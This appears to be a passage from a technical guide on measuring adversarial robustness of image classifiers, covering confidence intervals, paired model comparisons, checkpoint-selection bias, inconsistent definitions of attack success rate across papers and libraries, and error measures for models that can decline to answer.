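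*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) uses a more conservative bound, Hoeffding's inequality, which needs neither an estimate of $p$ nor a large sample. The paper measured robust loss on 5,000 random training examples because attacking all 60,000 or so would have exhausted the computer's memory. With 99% probability, the result was within about 0.02 of the true value. At $p=0.5$, the standard-error formula gives a slightly narrower 99% margin of 0.018.

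Both methods assume that the examples are independent. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examines DROP, a reading test for language models that has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong, and allowing for this made the standard error three times as large. The same problem would arise with images if a test set contained many frames from the same video. Restarts don't add examples either, so an evaluator who attacks 1,000 images 84 times each still has 1,000 examples.

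Many papers report no margin of error. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, criticizes researchers for largely treating test results as exact measurements and reporting them without error bars.

### When the target is a fixed test set

The first margin in the table treats the test images as a sample of all the images a model might meet. An evaluator who attacks 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to save time may only want to know what the full 10,000 would have given. The uncertainty is then smaller, because the sample already contains part of the answer. For $n$ images chosen at random from a test set of $N$, the standard error shrinks by the factor

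$$\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

The correction makes little difference for small subsets. It is 0.95 for 1,000 images out of 10,000, and 0.71 for 5,000. When $n=N$ it is zero, because every image has been tested. The RobustBench figures for CIFAR-10 therefore have no sampling error as descriptions of those 10,000 images, but they have a margin of about ±0.9 points as predictions for new images.

### How far subset results differ from full results

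*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* reports AutoAttack results for 25 published models on a random subset of 512 images and compares them with the RobustBench figures. For CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity norm, 10 of the 11 models scored higher on the subset. The average shift was 1.2 points and the largest was 3.0, from 56.17% to 59.18%. Under the L2 norm, seven of ten models scored lower, all by less than a point. All four ImageNet models scored higher, by 0.7 to 2.9 points, although RobustBench itself uses only 5,000 images for ImageNet.

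These shifts are no larger than expected, since at a robust accuracy of 62%, a random 512 of the 10,000 images have a 95% margin of ±4.1 points. The paper concludes that the subset is adequate because most gaps are below 1.5 points and the relative performance of the methods "remain[s] the same". Sixteen of the 25 gaps are below 1.5 points, but the claim about relative performance is too strong. One L-infinity model leads another of the same size by 60.75% to 60.04% on the full test set but trails it by 61.72% to 62.11% on the subset. At least two pairs of L2 models also switch order, each with a gap of less than half a point on the full set.

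The results for the 11 L-infinity models mostly shifted in the same direction because all were tested on the same images, which happened to be slightly easier than average. The shifts have a standard deviation of only 1.1 points, about half the standard error for a single model. A subset can therefore be more reliable for comparing models than for measuring any one of them.

In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, by contrast, a subset of 200 CIFAR-10 images gave clean accuracies about 2 points lower than either a 500-image subset or the full test set. The paper calls the 200 images "more challenging", but a gap of this size is not unusual, because the standard error with 200 images is at least 2 points for any accuracy between 10% and 90%. The gap could still mislead a reader who compared these results with those from another paper's subset.

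### Small samples and attacks that never succeed

The plain margin works badly when the sample is small or the rate is close to 0 or 1. Suppose a model has 2 robust errors in 100 images. The formula gives 2% ± 2.7 points, a range that starts below zero. If the model has no errors, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though 100 images are too few to establish that the true rate is zero.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated results for which they knew the true rate. With 100 examples, the plain 95% interval contained the truth only 92.5% of the time. Resampling the data many times, a popular alternative called the bootstrap, also gave intervals that were too narrow. They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for a measured rate $\hat p$ is

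$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The Wilson interval contains the true rates that would make the observed result unsurprising. It uses the standard error at each candidate rate rather than at the measured rate, so it never shrinks to a single point or extends outside the range from 0 to 1. For 2 errors in 100, it runs from 0.6% to 7.0%. For a robust accuracy of 74% on 100 images, it runs from 64.6% to 81.6%, which is close to the plain interval. There is also an "exact" interval, but Bowyer and colleagues found it wider than necessary.

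There is a shortcut for an attack that never succeeds. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent examples all survive is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the "rule of three", an attack that fails on all 100 test examples could plausibly still have a success rate of up to about 3%, and one that fails on all 1,000 could have a rate of up to 0.3%. Likewise, if an attack breaks all 100 images, the model's robust accuracy against it could still be as high as 3%. The rule is mostly useful for attack success rates, because robust test error is rarely exactly zero, which would also require the model to make no mistakes on clean examples.

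Those rates also have the disadvantage of leaving the clean mistakes out of their denominator. With $W$ clean mistakes among $n$ images, the standard error of the success rate $s$ is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/(n-W)}$. The verifiably robust network in 92nd place on RobustBench gets only about 447 of every 1,000 clean images right. On a random 1,000 images, its success rate of 27% would have a margin of ±4.1 points, compared with ±2.6 for the leader's rate, since the leader gets about 937 right. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* avoids unequal denominators by choosing a fixed number of correctly classified images, but a success rate near 50% still has a margin of ±4.4 points on its set of 500 images and ±9.8 on its set of 100.

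The smallest common malware set in the study of nine detectors had 54 samples. If an attack had failed against a detector on all 54, its true success rate could still plausibly have been 5.4%. One month's results on a set that small could not distinguish a detector with a 3% evasion rate from one with a 5% rate.

### Comparing two models on the same images

Suppose two models face the same attacks on the same 1,000 images, with these results:

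| | B survives | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A survives** | 455 | 35 |
| **A fails** | 60 | 450 |

Model A has a robust test error of 51.0% and model B 48.5%, a gap of 2.5 points.

Someone who had only the two percentages would have to treat them as results from independent samples. Each has a variance of about 0.25/1,000, so the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{1000}+\frac{0.25}{1000}} = 2.24 \text{ points}$$

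and $z = 2.5/2.24$, or about 1.1. If the models were equally robust, a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time, so the result is unclear.

The image-by-image results are much more informative. On 905 images the models either both survive or both fail, and these images contribute nothing to the gap. The other 95 decide it. If the models were equally robust, each of the 95 would be equally likely to go against A or against B, like a coin toss. The difference between the two counts would then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{95}$, or 9.7. The observed difference is 25, so

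$$z = \frac{60-35}{\sqrt{60+35}} \approx 2.6$$

By McNemar's test, a result this extreme would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The 95% interval for the gap is 0.6 to 4.4 points with pairing and −1.9 to 6.9 points without it.

Pairing helps because some images are hard for both models. If a sample contains many of them, both errors rise and the gap hardly changes. Independent samples would need more than 5,000 images per model to reach the same $z$. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites similar gains for language models, where pairing can be several times more powerful. Miller recommends that papers publish the paired differences and their standard errors, since readers can't work them out from two averages. A list of the images each model failed on would serve the same purpose.

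On the leaderboard, MeanSparse has a robust accuracy of 73.10%, and the network it modifies has 73.71%. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the gap of 61 images has a $z$ of about 1.0. The gap would be significant in a paired test if the two networks disagreed on fewer than about 970 of the 10,000 images. That seems likely, since one is a modified copy of the other, but only the image-by-image results could confirm it.

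An evaluator can also work out the number of images in advance. For two deterministic models that disagree on a share $d$ of images, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{d-\delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest gap worth detecting. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting such a gap and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. With 9.5% disagreement, as in the example, the numbers are:

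| Gap to detect | Images needed |
|---|---|
| 2.5 points | about 1,200 |
| 1 point | about 7,450 |
| 0.5 points | about 29,800 |

The difference in the example was clear with only 1,000 images, which was slightly lucky. The last row requires more images than the whole CIFAR-10 test set contains, so a half-point improvement would be hard to establish on that test set unless the two models disagreed on far fewer images.

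The paired test is also unreliable with very small samples. In simulations with up to 100 examples, Bowyer and colleagues found that a Bayesian version gave more accurate intervals.

### Variation between attack runs and training runs

These margins all describe uncertainty about the choice of images, but a robustness figure can also change with the attack's random seed. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four different seeds on each of four models. The largest standard deviation was 0.018 percentage points, or about two images in 10,000. Sampling error is more than 20 times larger, so repeating AutoAttack on a typical deterministic model is a poor use of time. This doesn't extend to models that are harder to attack, such as CCAT, which Stutz and colleagues could attack effectively only with multiple restarts.

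The software version can affect measured accuracy more than the random seed does. When Croce and colleagues changed the version of their image-processing software, the clean accuracy of the same ImageNet model changed by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight images out of 5,000.

Training also has random elements, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the training images, so two networks trained by the same recipe will have different robust errors. An interval computed from the test set applies to one trained network and does not measure how much robust error varies between training runs. This variation matters when a paper claims that its training method is better, because that is a claim about the recipe.

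*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* trained its models with three seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation. Three runs are much better than one but still give only a rough estimate of how much results vary. If the results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half the calculated value to six times that value.

Suppose we train three networks with each of two methods, and the robust errors within each group have a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The standard error of the gap between the two averages is $\sqrt{0.8^2/3+0.8^2/3}$, or 0.65 points. With so few runs, the gap must be at least about 2.8 standard errors, or 1.8 points, to be significant at the usual 5% level. Reducing this uncertainty requires training more networks rather than testing each one on more images.

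### Choosing a checkpoint on the test data

Researchers usually save a network at several points during training and keep the best of these checkpoints. This matters a lot in adversarial training because robust test error often rises again late in training. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, compared 19 training methods on CIFAR-10 with and without this selection. Selecting the best checkpoint reduced the robust test error of ordinary adversarial training from 62.8% to 54.6%, but made no difference for some methods. The error of weight averaging fell from 60.0% to 53.0%, which moved it from the lower half of the ranking to second place.

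If a researcher chooses a checkpoint by its error on the test images and then reports that same error, the reported figure will tend to be too low, because the chosen checkpoint is partly the best network and partly the luckiest on those images. Suppose the researcher tests 30 equally robust checkpoints on 1,000 images, and any two disagree on 95 of them, as in the earlier example. The chance variation specific to each checkpoint then has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The lowest of 30 such values is on average about two standard deviations below the mean, so the reported error would be about 1.4 points too low. The bias is probably smaller in practice, because real checkpoints are not equally robust and usually only a few are close to the best, but it still matters when a paper claims an improvement of one point.

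Selecting the checkpoint on one set of images and measuring its robust error on another avoids this bias. In the 2021 experiments, Stutz and colleagues checked the network every fifth epoch (a full pass through the training data) with a quick PGD attack on the last 500 test images, then ran AutoAttack on the first 1,000. A selection set of 500 may be too small to identify the best checkpoint, but it doesn't bias the final measurement. That measurement still has sampling error. After selection, 12 of their 19 methods had robust errors between 53.0% and 54.8%, each with a margin of ±3.1 points, so the order of those 12 means little without a paired comparison.

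A whole field can also overfit to a test set by repeatedly publishing whatever scores best on it. RobustBench scored the 98 models counted by *VanillaBench* on the same 10,000 images, and many of the models' designers had seen earlier results on those images. Croce and colleagues also attacked leaderboard models on other datasets, including CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set built to resemble the original. Robust accuracy there correlated strongly with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the broad ranking probably reflects more than luck with particular images, although the correlation can't establish which of two models half a point apart is more robust.

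### Getting more from a limited number of attacks

Clean predictions are cheap, so an evaluator can find the clean error $c$ on the whole test set and attack only images that the model classifies correctly. If $n$ such images, chosen at random, give a success rate $s$, the robust test error is $c+(1-c)s$. Since $c$ is known exactly for that test set, the standard error is only

$$(1-c)\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

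Attacking 1,000 correctly classified images, instead of 1,000 chosen from the whole test set, would shrink the margin for the verifiably robust network from ±2.9 points to ±1.2. The gain is largest for models that misclassify many clean images. The margin for Mądry and colleagues' network would shrink only from ±3.1 to ±2.7.

*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) estimates which test images an attack would break. The method attacks 500 random images and finds the threshold on the logit margin, the gap between the network's two highest raw scores, that best separates fragile images from robust ones. It then applies this threshold to the other images without attacking them. The paper reports accurate estimates of AutoAttack results on test sets of 10,000 images. The method requires a network whose margins reliably indicate how close an image is to the decision boundary, so a new defence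 that distorts the scores would still need to be tested with the full attack.

Testing more images does not correct for a weak attack. DiffPure's original robust accuracy was measured on 512 images, with a margin of error of ±3.9 points. Running the same attacks on all 10,000 images would have reduced the margin to ±0.9 points. A later full-gradient attack lowered the figure by almost 28 points, far more than either margin. When computation is limited, a stronger attack on fewer images can be better.

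## Comparing robustness numbers from different papers

A narrow margin of error doesn't help a reader compare two papers' results if they measure different things. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the attack breaks 300 of the 850 right answers and corrects 20 of the 150 wrong ones, and the robust test error is 45%. Under published definitions, a paper could also report an "attack success rate" of 25.9%, 35.3% or 43% for this model, and an "adversarial accuracy" of 63% or 64.7%.

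### Conflicting definitions in papers

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues divided the number of broken images by the number the model had classified correctly, which gives 35.3% here. A month later, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* defined the rate as the share of all evaluation examples that the model gets wrong after the attack. For untargeted attacks, this is the error on the perturbed set, which is 43% here.

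Readers have to check how a paper chose its images as well as what it divided by, because the formula alone would mislead them. The July paper's protocol keeps only the examples that every system under comparison answered correctly before the attack. On such a set the two definitions give the same number, because there are no mistakes on unattacked images to count.

The same paper reports a third rate, for transfer attacks, in which the attacker designs an altered image against one model and tries it on another. This "normalized" rate is the success rate of the transferred images divided by that of a direct attack on the second model. If transferred images succeed 20% of the time and direct attacks 40%, the normalized rate is 50%. Readers can't recover an error rate from the normalized rate without one of the other two numbers.

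Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, use "adversarial accuracy" for the share of examples whose prediction stays the same under every allowed change, whether it is right or wrong. In the example, 550 right answers and 80 wrong ones stay the same, which makes 63%. They then define a success rate as

$$\eta = 1-\frac{\text{adversarial accuracy}}{\text{accuracy}} = 1-\frac{0.63}{0.85} = 25.9\%$$

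The 80 stable mistakes are in the numerator but not the denominator, so the result is too low. With no attack, every prediction stays the same and the formula gives 1 − 1/0.85, or −17.6%. Gerlach and colleagues choose ε for each dataset to aim for a 10% success rate. Taken literally, their formula would require 23.5% of predictions to change for a model with 85% accuracy, but only 10% for a perfectly accurate one.

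Definitions can also change within a paper. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides the number of successful untargeted attacks by the number of correctly classified images, but divides the number of successful targeted attacks by the number of all images. One of its ImageNet models, ALP, classifies 49.0% of clean images correctly, so on the paper's sample of 1,000 images, ALP's untargeted success rate is a share of about 490 images and its targeted success rate is a share of all 1,000.

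The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes the success rate as the percentage of attacks that cause a wrong output. This description doesn't specify how to count images that the model misclassifies without an attack, and it counts attacks instead of images. Suppose an evaluator tries all nine wrong labels on each of 100 images, and exactly one attempt succeeds on each of 50 images. The success rate is then 50 out of 900 attacks, or 5.6%, even though the attacker can break half of the images.

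### What attack libraries compute

Many evaluators use the metrics built into an attack library, and these differ too. HEART extends the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), the library with the weak version of APGD. HEART's *Glossary* defines "robust accuracy" over all samples and "adversarial accuracy" over the samples the model got right before the attack. The code published by HEART (2024) matches these definitions, but it computes robust accuracy without using the clean predictions, so the 20 corrected images count as right and the result is 57% instead of 55%.

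The "adversarial accuracy" function in Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.metrics.classification._binary_classification* computes different quantities depending on whether the user supplies true labels. With labels, it follows the library's documentation and covers only examples the model initially classified correctly. Without them, it computes the share of all predictions that stay the same under attack. On the function's four-example demonstration, the result is 66.7% with labels and would be 50% without them.

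SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.metrics.classification* computes the untargeted success rate as one minus the accuracy on the attacked images. It also has a function that combines several attacks on each image and counts the image as correct only if the model classifies every version correctly. If an evaluator passes the clean test set to this function as one more "attack", in the same order as the others, the function returns exactly the robust accuracy.

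Foolbox has changed how it treats images that the model misclassifies before any attack. According to its *FAQ*, written for an earlier version, the library does not attack these images. It returns each one unchanged as a successful attack of size zero, so a wrong prediction can't become right. A later example, *single_attack_pytorch_resnet18.py*, reports one minus the average attack success as robust accuracy and checks it by measuring accuracy on the altered images. That check counts an image as correct even if the model classified it correctly only after the attack.

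| Library and term | Calculation | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| HEART, robust accuracy | right after the attack ÷ all | 57% |
| HEART, adversarial accuracy | right before and after ÷ right before | 64.7% |
| Holistic AI, with labels | right before and after ÷ right before | 64.7% |
| Holistic AI, without labels | same answer before and after ÷ all | 63% |
| SecML-Torch, attack success rate | wrong after the attack ÷ all | 43% |
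| SecML-Torch, joined accuracy with the clean set added | right before and after ÷ all | 55% |

Library documentation sometimes does not fully define a successful attack. The page for Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.utils* lists clean images, altered images and correct labels as inputs to its success function, but does not say whether a clean mistake counts as a success. Foolbox describes an untargeted adversarial example as one whose predicted class "is not the original class", which could mean the true label or the model's prediction on the clean image. Perceptron, another robustness library, uses the same wording, and its code compares the prediction with whatever label the user supplies. If the user supplies the model's own clean predictions, the function measures changes in prediction.

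### Questions to ask, in order

1. Which examples are in the denominator? They may be all test examples, those that the model got right, or those that several models got right. If a paper gives no formula, its result at ε = 0 is a useful clue. An error over all examples starts at the clean error, while a success rate over correct ones starts at zero.
2. Which label is the reference? It may be the true label, the model's first answer or the attacker's target. A prediction-change rate also starts at zero, so the first question alone can't identify it.
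3. Which norm and budget did the attacker have, and in what units?
4. Which attacks did the evaluator run, for how many steps and restarts, and did the evaluator join the results per example?
5. How many examples did the evaluator attack, and how did they choose them? The number sets the margin of error, and a selection that isn't random can shift the result however many examples there are.

Many networks standardize their inputs by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation, which is about 0.20 for CIFAR-10 colour values. If an evaluator applies the usual budget of 8/255 to the standardized inputs, the attacker can change the original values by only about 1.6/255.

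A model's robust error under one norm gives at best a bound on its robust error under another. Any change to a CIFAR-10 image that moves no value by more than 2.3/255 has an L2 length of at most 0.5, so a model's true robust error at an L2 budget of 0.5 is an upper limit on its L-infinity error at 2.3/255, but not at 8/255. Designers also build models for different budgets, so the results they report at those budgets are not comparable. Of the eight CIFAR-10 models that Dong and colleagues tested, two were meant for 8/255, one for 2/255 and two for L2 changes.

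The name of an attack isn't enough to answer the fourth question. Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of two defences could reverse when the same attack ran for more steps. SecML-Torch's tutorial *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks* runs PGD through three libraries on the same five CIFAR-10 images, with the same settings and no random start. When the target label was "dog", two of the versions succeeded on all five images and the third succeeded on one. Five images are far too few to measure a model's robustness, but the model, images and settings were identical, so the difference must come from the software. In the tutorial's untargeted test, the text gives ten steps but the code runs five.

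### Converting a published figure

Once we know the denominator and the reference label, we can convert some figures exactly and others only to a range. We write $c$ for the clean error on the attacked images.

| Published figure | Robust test error | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate over correct images, $s$ | $c+(1-c)s$ | 45% |
| Share of correct images that stay correct, $q$ | $1-(1-c)q$ | 45% |
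| Error on the perturbed set, $e$ | from the larger of $c$ and $e$, up to $c+e$ | 43% to 58% |
| Prediction-change rate, $p$ | from the larger of $c$ and $p$, up to $c+p$ | 37% to 52% |

The ranges are wide because the published figure doesn't show what happened to the clean mistakes, the images the model misclassified before any attack. When that figure is the error on the perturbed set, the robust test error is usually near the bottom of the range, since most attacks push answers away from the true label. If the evaluator left the clean mistakes unaltered, the two errors are equal. A targeted success rate over all images gives only a lower bound on the robust test error, provided the target is never the true label.

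Suppose one paper reports a clean accuracy of 88% and a success rate of 40% over correctly classified images. Its model has a robust test error of

$$0.12 + 0.88\times 0.40 = 47.2\%$$

A second paper reports a clean accuracy of 85% and a success rate of 45%, but it counts the clean mistakes as successes and divides by all images. Its robust test error is therefore 45%, which is lower than the first paper's even though its reported success rate is higher. Applying the first paper's formula here would count the clean mistakes twice and give 53.3%.

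Suppose a third paper attacks 1,000 images chosen because each shows a single large object, and the attack succeeds on 40% of those that the model classifies correctly. The paper gives a clean accuracy of 90% for the whole test set but none for the 1,000 images. The robust error on these images is 41.2% if the model misclassifies 2% of them and 52% if it misclassifies 20%, so the reader can conclude only that the error is at least 40%. If the paper had chosen the images at random, the reader could reasonably use the 90% figure and estimate a robust error of 46%.

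Clean accuracy isn't enough to convert an attack success rate to robust test error when a paper reports attacks only on images that all its models get right. *Shared Vulnerabilities* reports that transferred attacks at 4/255 succeeded 80.4% of the time on average against defences that clean an image before classifying it. This average doesn't give the robust test error of any one defence, because it covers several defences and leaves out images that only some of them got right.

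### Curves, areas and medians

Some papers find the smallest change that makes the model wrong on each image, so they don't have to choose a single budget. Some attacks search for this change directly. For attacks that need a fixed budget, Dong and colleagues use a binary search over the budget ε. The robust test error at any ε is the share of images whose smallest change is at most ε, so one set of measurements gives the error at every budget. An image that an attack breaks at 4/255 also counts as broken at 8/255, even if a separate run at 8/255 fails.

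Suppose these are the smallest changes that make each of two models misclassify ten images, in units of 1/255 under the L-infinity norm. A zero means the model misclassifies the unchanged image.

- Model A: 0, 3, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12
- Model B: 0, 0, 0, 5, 8, 8, 11, 13, 14, 16

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 10% | 30% | A |
| Robust test error at 4/255 | 20% | 30% | A |
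| Robust test error at 8/255 | 70% | 60% | B |
| Area under robust accuracy, up to 8/255 | 5.6 | 5.3 | A |
| Area under robust accuracy, whole curve | 6.3 | 7.5 | B |
| Median smallest change | 6 | 8 | B |
| Median over correctly classified images | 6 | 11 | B |

The curves meet at 5/255, where each model fails on four images. A is ahead by ten points at 4/255 and B is ahead by ten at 8/255, so two papers that each tested at only one of these values would rank the models in opposite order.

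The area under the whole robust accuracy curve is the average smallest change that breaks an image, with clean mistakes counted as zeros, because an image that breaks at distance $d$ adds $1/N$ to robust accuracy at every budget below $d$, and so $d/N$ to the area. If the curve stops at 8/255, no image can add more than $8/N$ (in units of 1/255), so B's images that break only at 11/255 or beyond add no more than if they broke at 8/255. This is why the area up to 8/255 is larger for A even though B is more robust at 8/255 itself, and why an area can't be interpreted without its cut-off.

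Cinà and colleagues use areas to compare attacks on the same model, where a smaller area means a stronger attack. They warn against comparing areas between models with different clean accuracies, because the curves start at different heights. The whole area equals clean accuracy times the average distance over correctly classified images, which is 0.9 × 7.0 for A and 0.7 × 10.7 for B. Dividing by clean accuracy removes the difference in starting height, but the two averages are then taken over different sets of images.

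The median smallest change is the budget at which robust test error reaches 50%. Clean mistakes lower it because they count toward the 50% before any attack. The verifiably robust network in 92nd place on RobustBench has a clean error of 55.27%, so its median is zero however well it resists attacks on the other images. The ordinary network in last place has a clean error of 5.22%, so its median is above zero, even though it classifies no images correctly under attack at a budget of 8/255.

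*Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) reports both kinds of summary for four CIFAR-10 networks, all with a clean error of about 4%. The distances are in the L2 norm.

| Training | Error at ε = 0.1 | Median smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.98% | 0.09 |
| Adversarial, one-step L-infinity attack | 24.63% | 0.18 |
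| Adversarial, one-step L2 attack | 13.54% | 0.30 |
| L2 attack plus two further defences | 12.12% | 0.56 |

The two further defences reduce the error at a budget of 0.1 by only 1.4 points but nearly double the median size of the smallest successful change. Both results can be right, because few images still counted as errors at 0.1 and the extra robustness appears at larger budgets. However, attacks may miss the smallest change that works, so the measured median can be too high but never too low.

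The table also shows that the two summaries can be partly converted into each other. If the error at ε is above 50%, the median is at most ε, as it is for the ordinary network. An error below 50% suggests a median above ε, but a stronger attack could show that the median is ε or less.

Measures of perturbation size also need a rule for failed attacks. Earlier versions of Foolbox gave them an infinite distance, so a single failure makes the average infinite, but the median stays finite as long as attacks break more than half of the images. Holistic AI's "empirical robustness" averages the relative size of the perturbation over only the images whose prediction changed. If no prediction changes, the function returns zero, so a model that resisted every attack would get the lowest possible score.

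Larger images can also be easier to attack by one distance measure and harder by another. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the mean squared change per colour value needed for a 90% success rate. For an undefended CLIP-based network that identified vegetable seeds, this fell tenfold, from 0.00000174 on 64-by-64 images to 0.000000173 on 400-by-400 images. But the larger images have 39 times as many colour values, so the L2 length, which is the square root of the mean squared change times the number of values, rose from 0.15 to 0.29.

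### Robustness to random changes

Some papers test a model with random noise instead of an attack. This suits questions about poor cameras or faulty sensors, where nobody is choosing the change to cause an error. It replaces the maximum in the definition of robust test error with a probability:

$$\text{average-case error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x_n+\delta)\neq y_n\big]$$

The average-case error depends on the distribution of the noise $\delta$ as well as its size. The clean image has no special role in this average, so noise that corrects mistakes can make the average-case error lower than the clean error.

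A linear classifier shows how much the two measures can differ. On a 784-pixel MNIST image, an attacker with a budget of 0.25 can shift the score by 196 times the average absolute weight. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.25 at random, most of the changes cancel. For weights of equal size, the random shift has a standard deviation of $0.25\times\sqrt{784}$, or 7 times the weight, which is 28 times smaller than the attacker's shift. The ratio would be 55 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and both ratios are smaller when the weights are unequal in size.

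Suppose an image's score is on the correct side of the decision threshold by 20 times the weight. An attacker can easily change the image so that it is misclassified, but a random change of the same size causes a misclassification only about 0.2% of the time. If every test image were like this, the robust test error would be 100% and the average-case error would be about 0.2%.

Real networks show a similar gap. In the MNIST experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, the random noise lowered accuracy far less than the designed changes did, even though the noise was about 17 times as large.

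The reported error also depends on how the evaluator combines random trials. In the linear example with 1,000 random changes per image, averaging the results gives an error of about 0.2%, while counting an image as an error if any of its changes causes a misclassification gives about 86%. The second figure is a lower bound on robust test error, obtained with a weak attack, and doesn't measure the average case.

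"Average case" sometimes means random changes, but Finlay and colleagues use it for a bound on the average loss over all images when an attacker alters each one. Their "worst case" is a bound that holds for every image.

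## Counting errors when a model may decline to answer

Some classifiers decline to answer when their confidence is low, so that a person or a slower system can take over. The plain definition of robust test error doesn't suit them because it counts a refusal, which never matches the true label, as an error. A model that detects an attack and declines to answer therefore scores no better than one that misclassifies the attacked example.

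Ignoring refusals and scoring the most confident label is no fairer. A network trained with CCAT, the low-confidence training method of Stutz and colleagues, often gives an altered image the wrong top label, but with low confidence. Under one attack on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 0.03, a CCAT network had a robust test error of 95.0% when it had to answer and 63.0% when it could decline. An adversarially trained network had almost the same error either way (61.3% and 60.9%).

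An evaluator can't treat every refusal as harmless, because a model that refuses every input would then have no errors. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) notes the same problem in tests without attacks, where a model that refuses every input meets any accuracy requirement on the inputs it accepts.

### The confidence-thresholded error

Stutz and colleagues first choose a confidence threshold τ, below which the model rejects an input. They take 1,000 clean test images that they don't attack and set τ so that the model accepts at least 99% of the ones it classifies correctly. They set τ separately for each model, and for CCAT on SVHN it is about 0.6.

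They then define

$$\mathrm{RErr}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon,\;c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_n+\delta)\ne y_n\big]}{\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{1}\big[c(x_n+\delta)\ge\tau\big]}$$

where $c(x)$ is the model's confidence in the label it gives to $x$. The numerator is the number of test examples for which some allowed change, including no change, produces a wrong answer that the model accepts. The denominator is the number for which some allowed change produces any accepted answer, right or wrong. An example drops out only if the model rejects every version of it.

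If τ = 0, every answer passes the threshold, because confidence is never negative. The condition in the numerator then excludes nothing, the denominator equals $N$, and the formula becomes plain robust test error.

An attacker must also make the model confident in the wrong label, so Stutz and colleagues used an attack that maximises the confidence of the most likely wrong label. The attack needed many steps to work well against CCAT. On SVHN, CCAT's error was 5.0% after 200 steps and 22.8% after 1,000. Over the same range, the adversarially trained network's error rose only from 46.2% to 49.9%.

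The choice of a 99% requirement can affect the result. When Stutz and colleagues relaxed it to 98%, most errors hardly changed, but CCAT's error on SVHN at a budget of 0.06 fell from 53.1% to 44.1%. A thresholded error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of clean images the model was allowed to reject.

A common alternative, the area under the ROC curve, avoids choosing a threshold by measuring how well confidence separates clean from attacked images over all possible thresholds, including impractical ones that would reject half of the clean images. Among seven versions of CCAT on SVHN, the one with the best area (0.74) had a thresholded error of 43.0%, while one with an area of 0.64 had an error of 32.8%.

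### When the model rejects the clean image

For each example, an evaluator has the clean image and the most damaging altered image that the attacks found. Stutz and colleagues count the example in the numerator if the model accepts and misclassifies either version, and in the denominator if it accepts either version. The table applies this rule to 1,000 invented test images.

| Clean image | Altered image | Images | In the numerator | In the denominator | False positive |
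|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | Right or rejected | 500 | no | yes | no |
| Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | 330 | yes | yes | yes |
| Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Right, rejected | Rejected | 3 | no | no | no |
| Wrong, accepted | Any result | 100 | yes | yes | no |
| Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted | 40 | yes | yes | no |
| Wrong, rejected | Rejected | 22 | no | no | no |

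The thresholded robust error is 475/975, or 48.7%.

The paper's appendix highlights two of these rows. In one, which covers 5 images, the model would have labelled the clean image correctly but wasn't confident enough to answer, and the attack produced a confident mistake. An evaluator who removed all rejected clean images before attacking would miss these errors.

In the other case, which covers 40 images, the model misclassified the clean image but rejected it, so the mistake did no harm until the attack raised the model's confidence above the threshold. Researchers who study detectors usually report a false positive rate, which measures how often successful attacks get past the detector. Stutz and colleagues explain in the notes to their code that this rate counts an attack as successful only if the model classified the clean image correctly. The rate therefore leaves out these 40 images,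 even though the attack turned their rejections into accepted wrong answers.

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training and Detection* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) used an earlier version of the formula that left these images out of both the numerator and the denominator. That version would give 435/935, or 46.5%, for the same model.

### False positive rate and robust error on CIFAR-10

The false positive rate also leaves out clean mistakes that the model accepts, and this omission can change which model looks better. The table compares ordinary adversarial training with CCAT. Both networks could reject inputs, with thresholds set by the 99% rule. The last row shows results for an attack that can change only a three-pixel border around the image.

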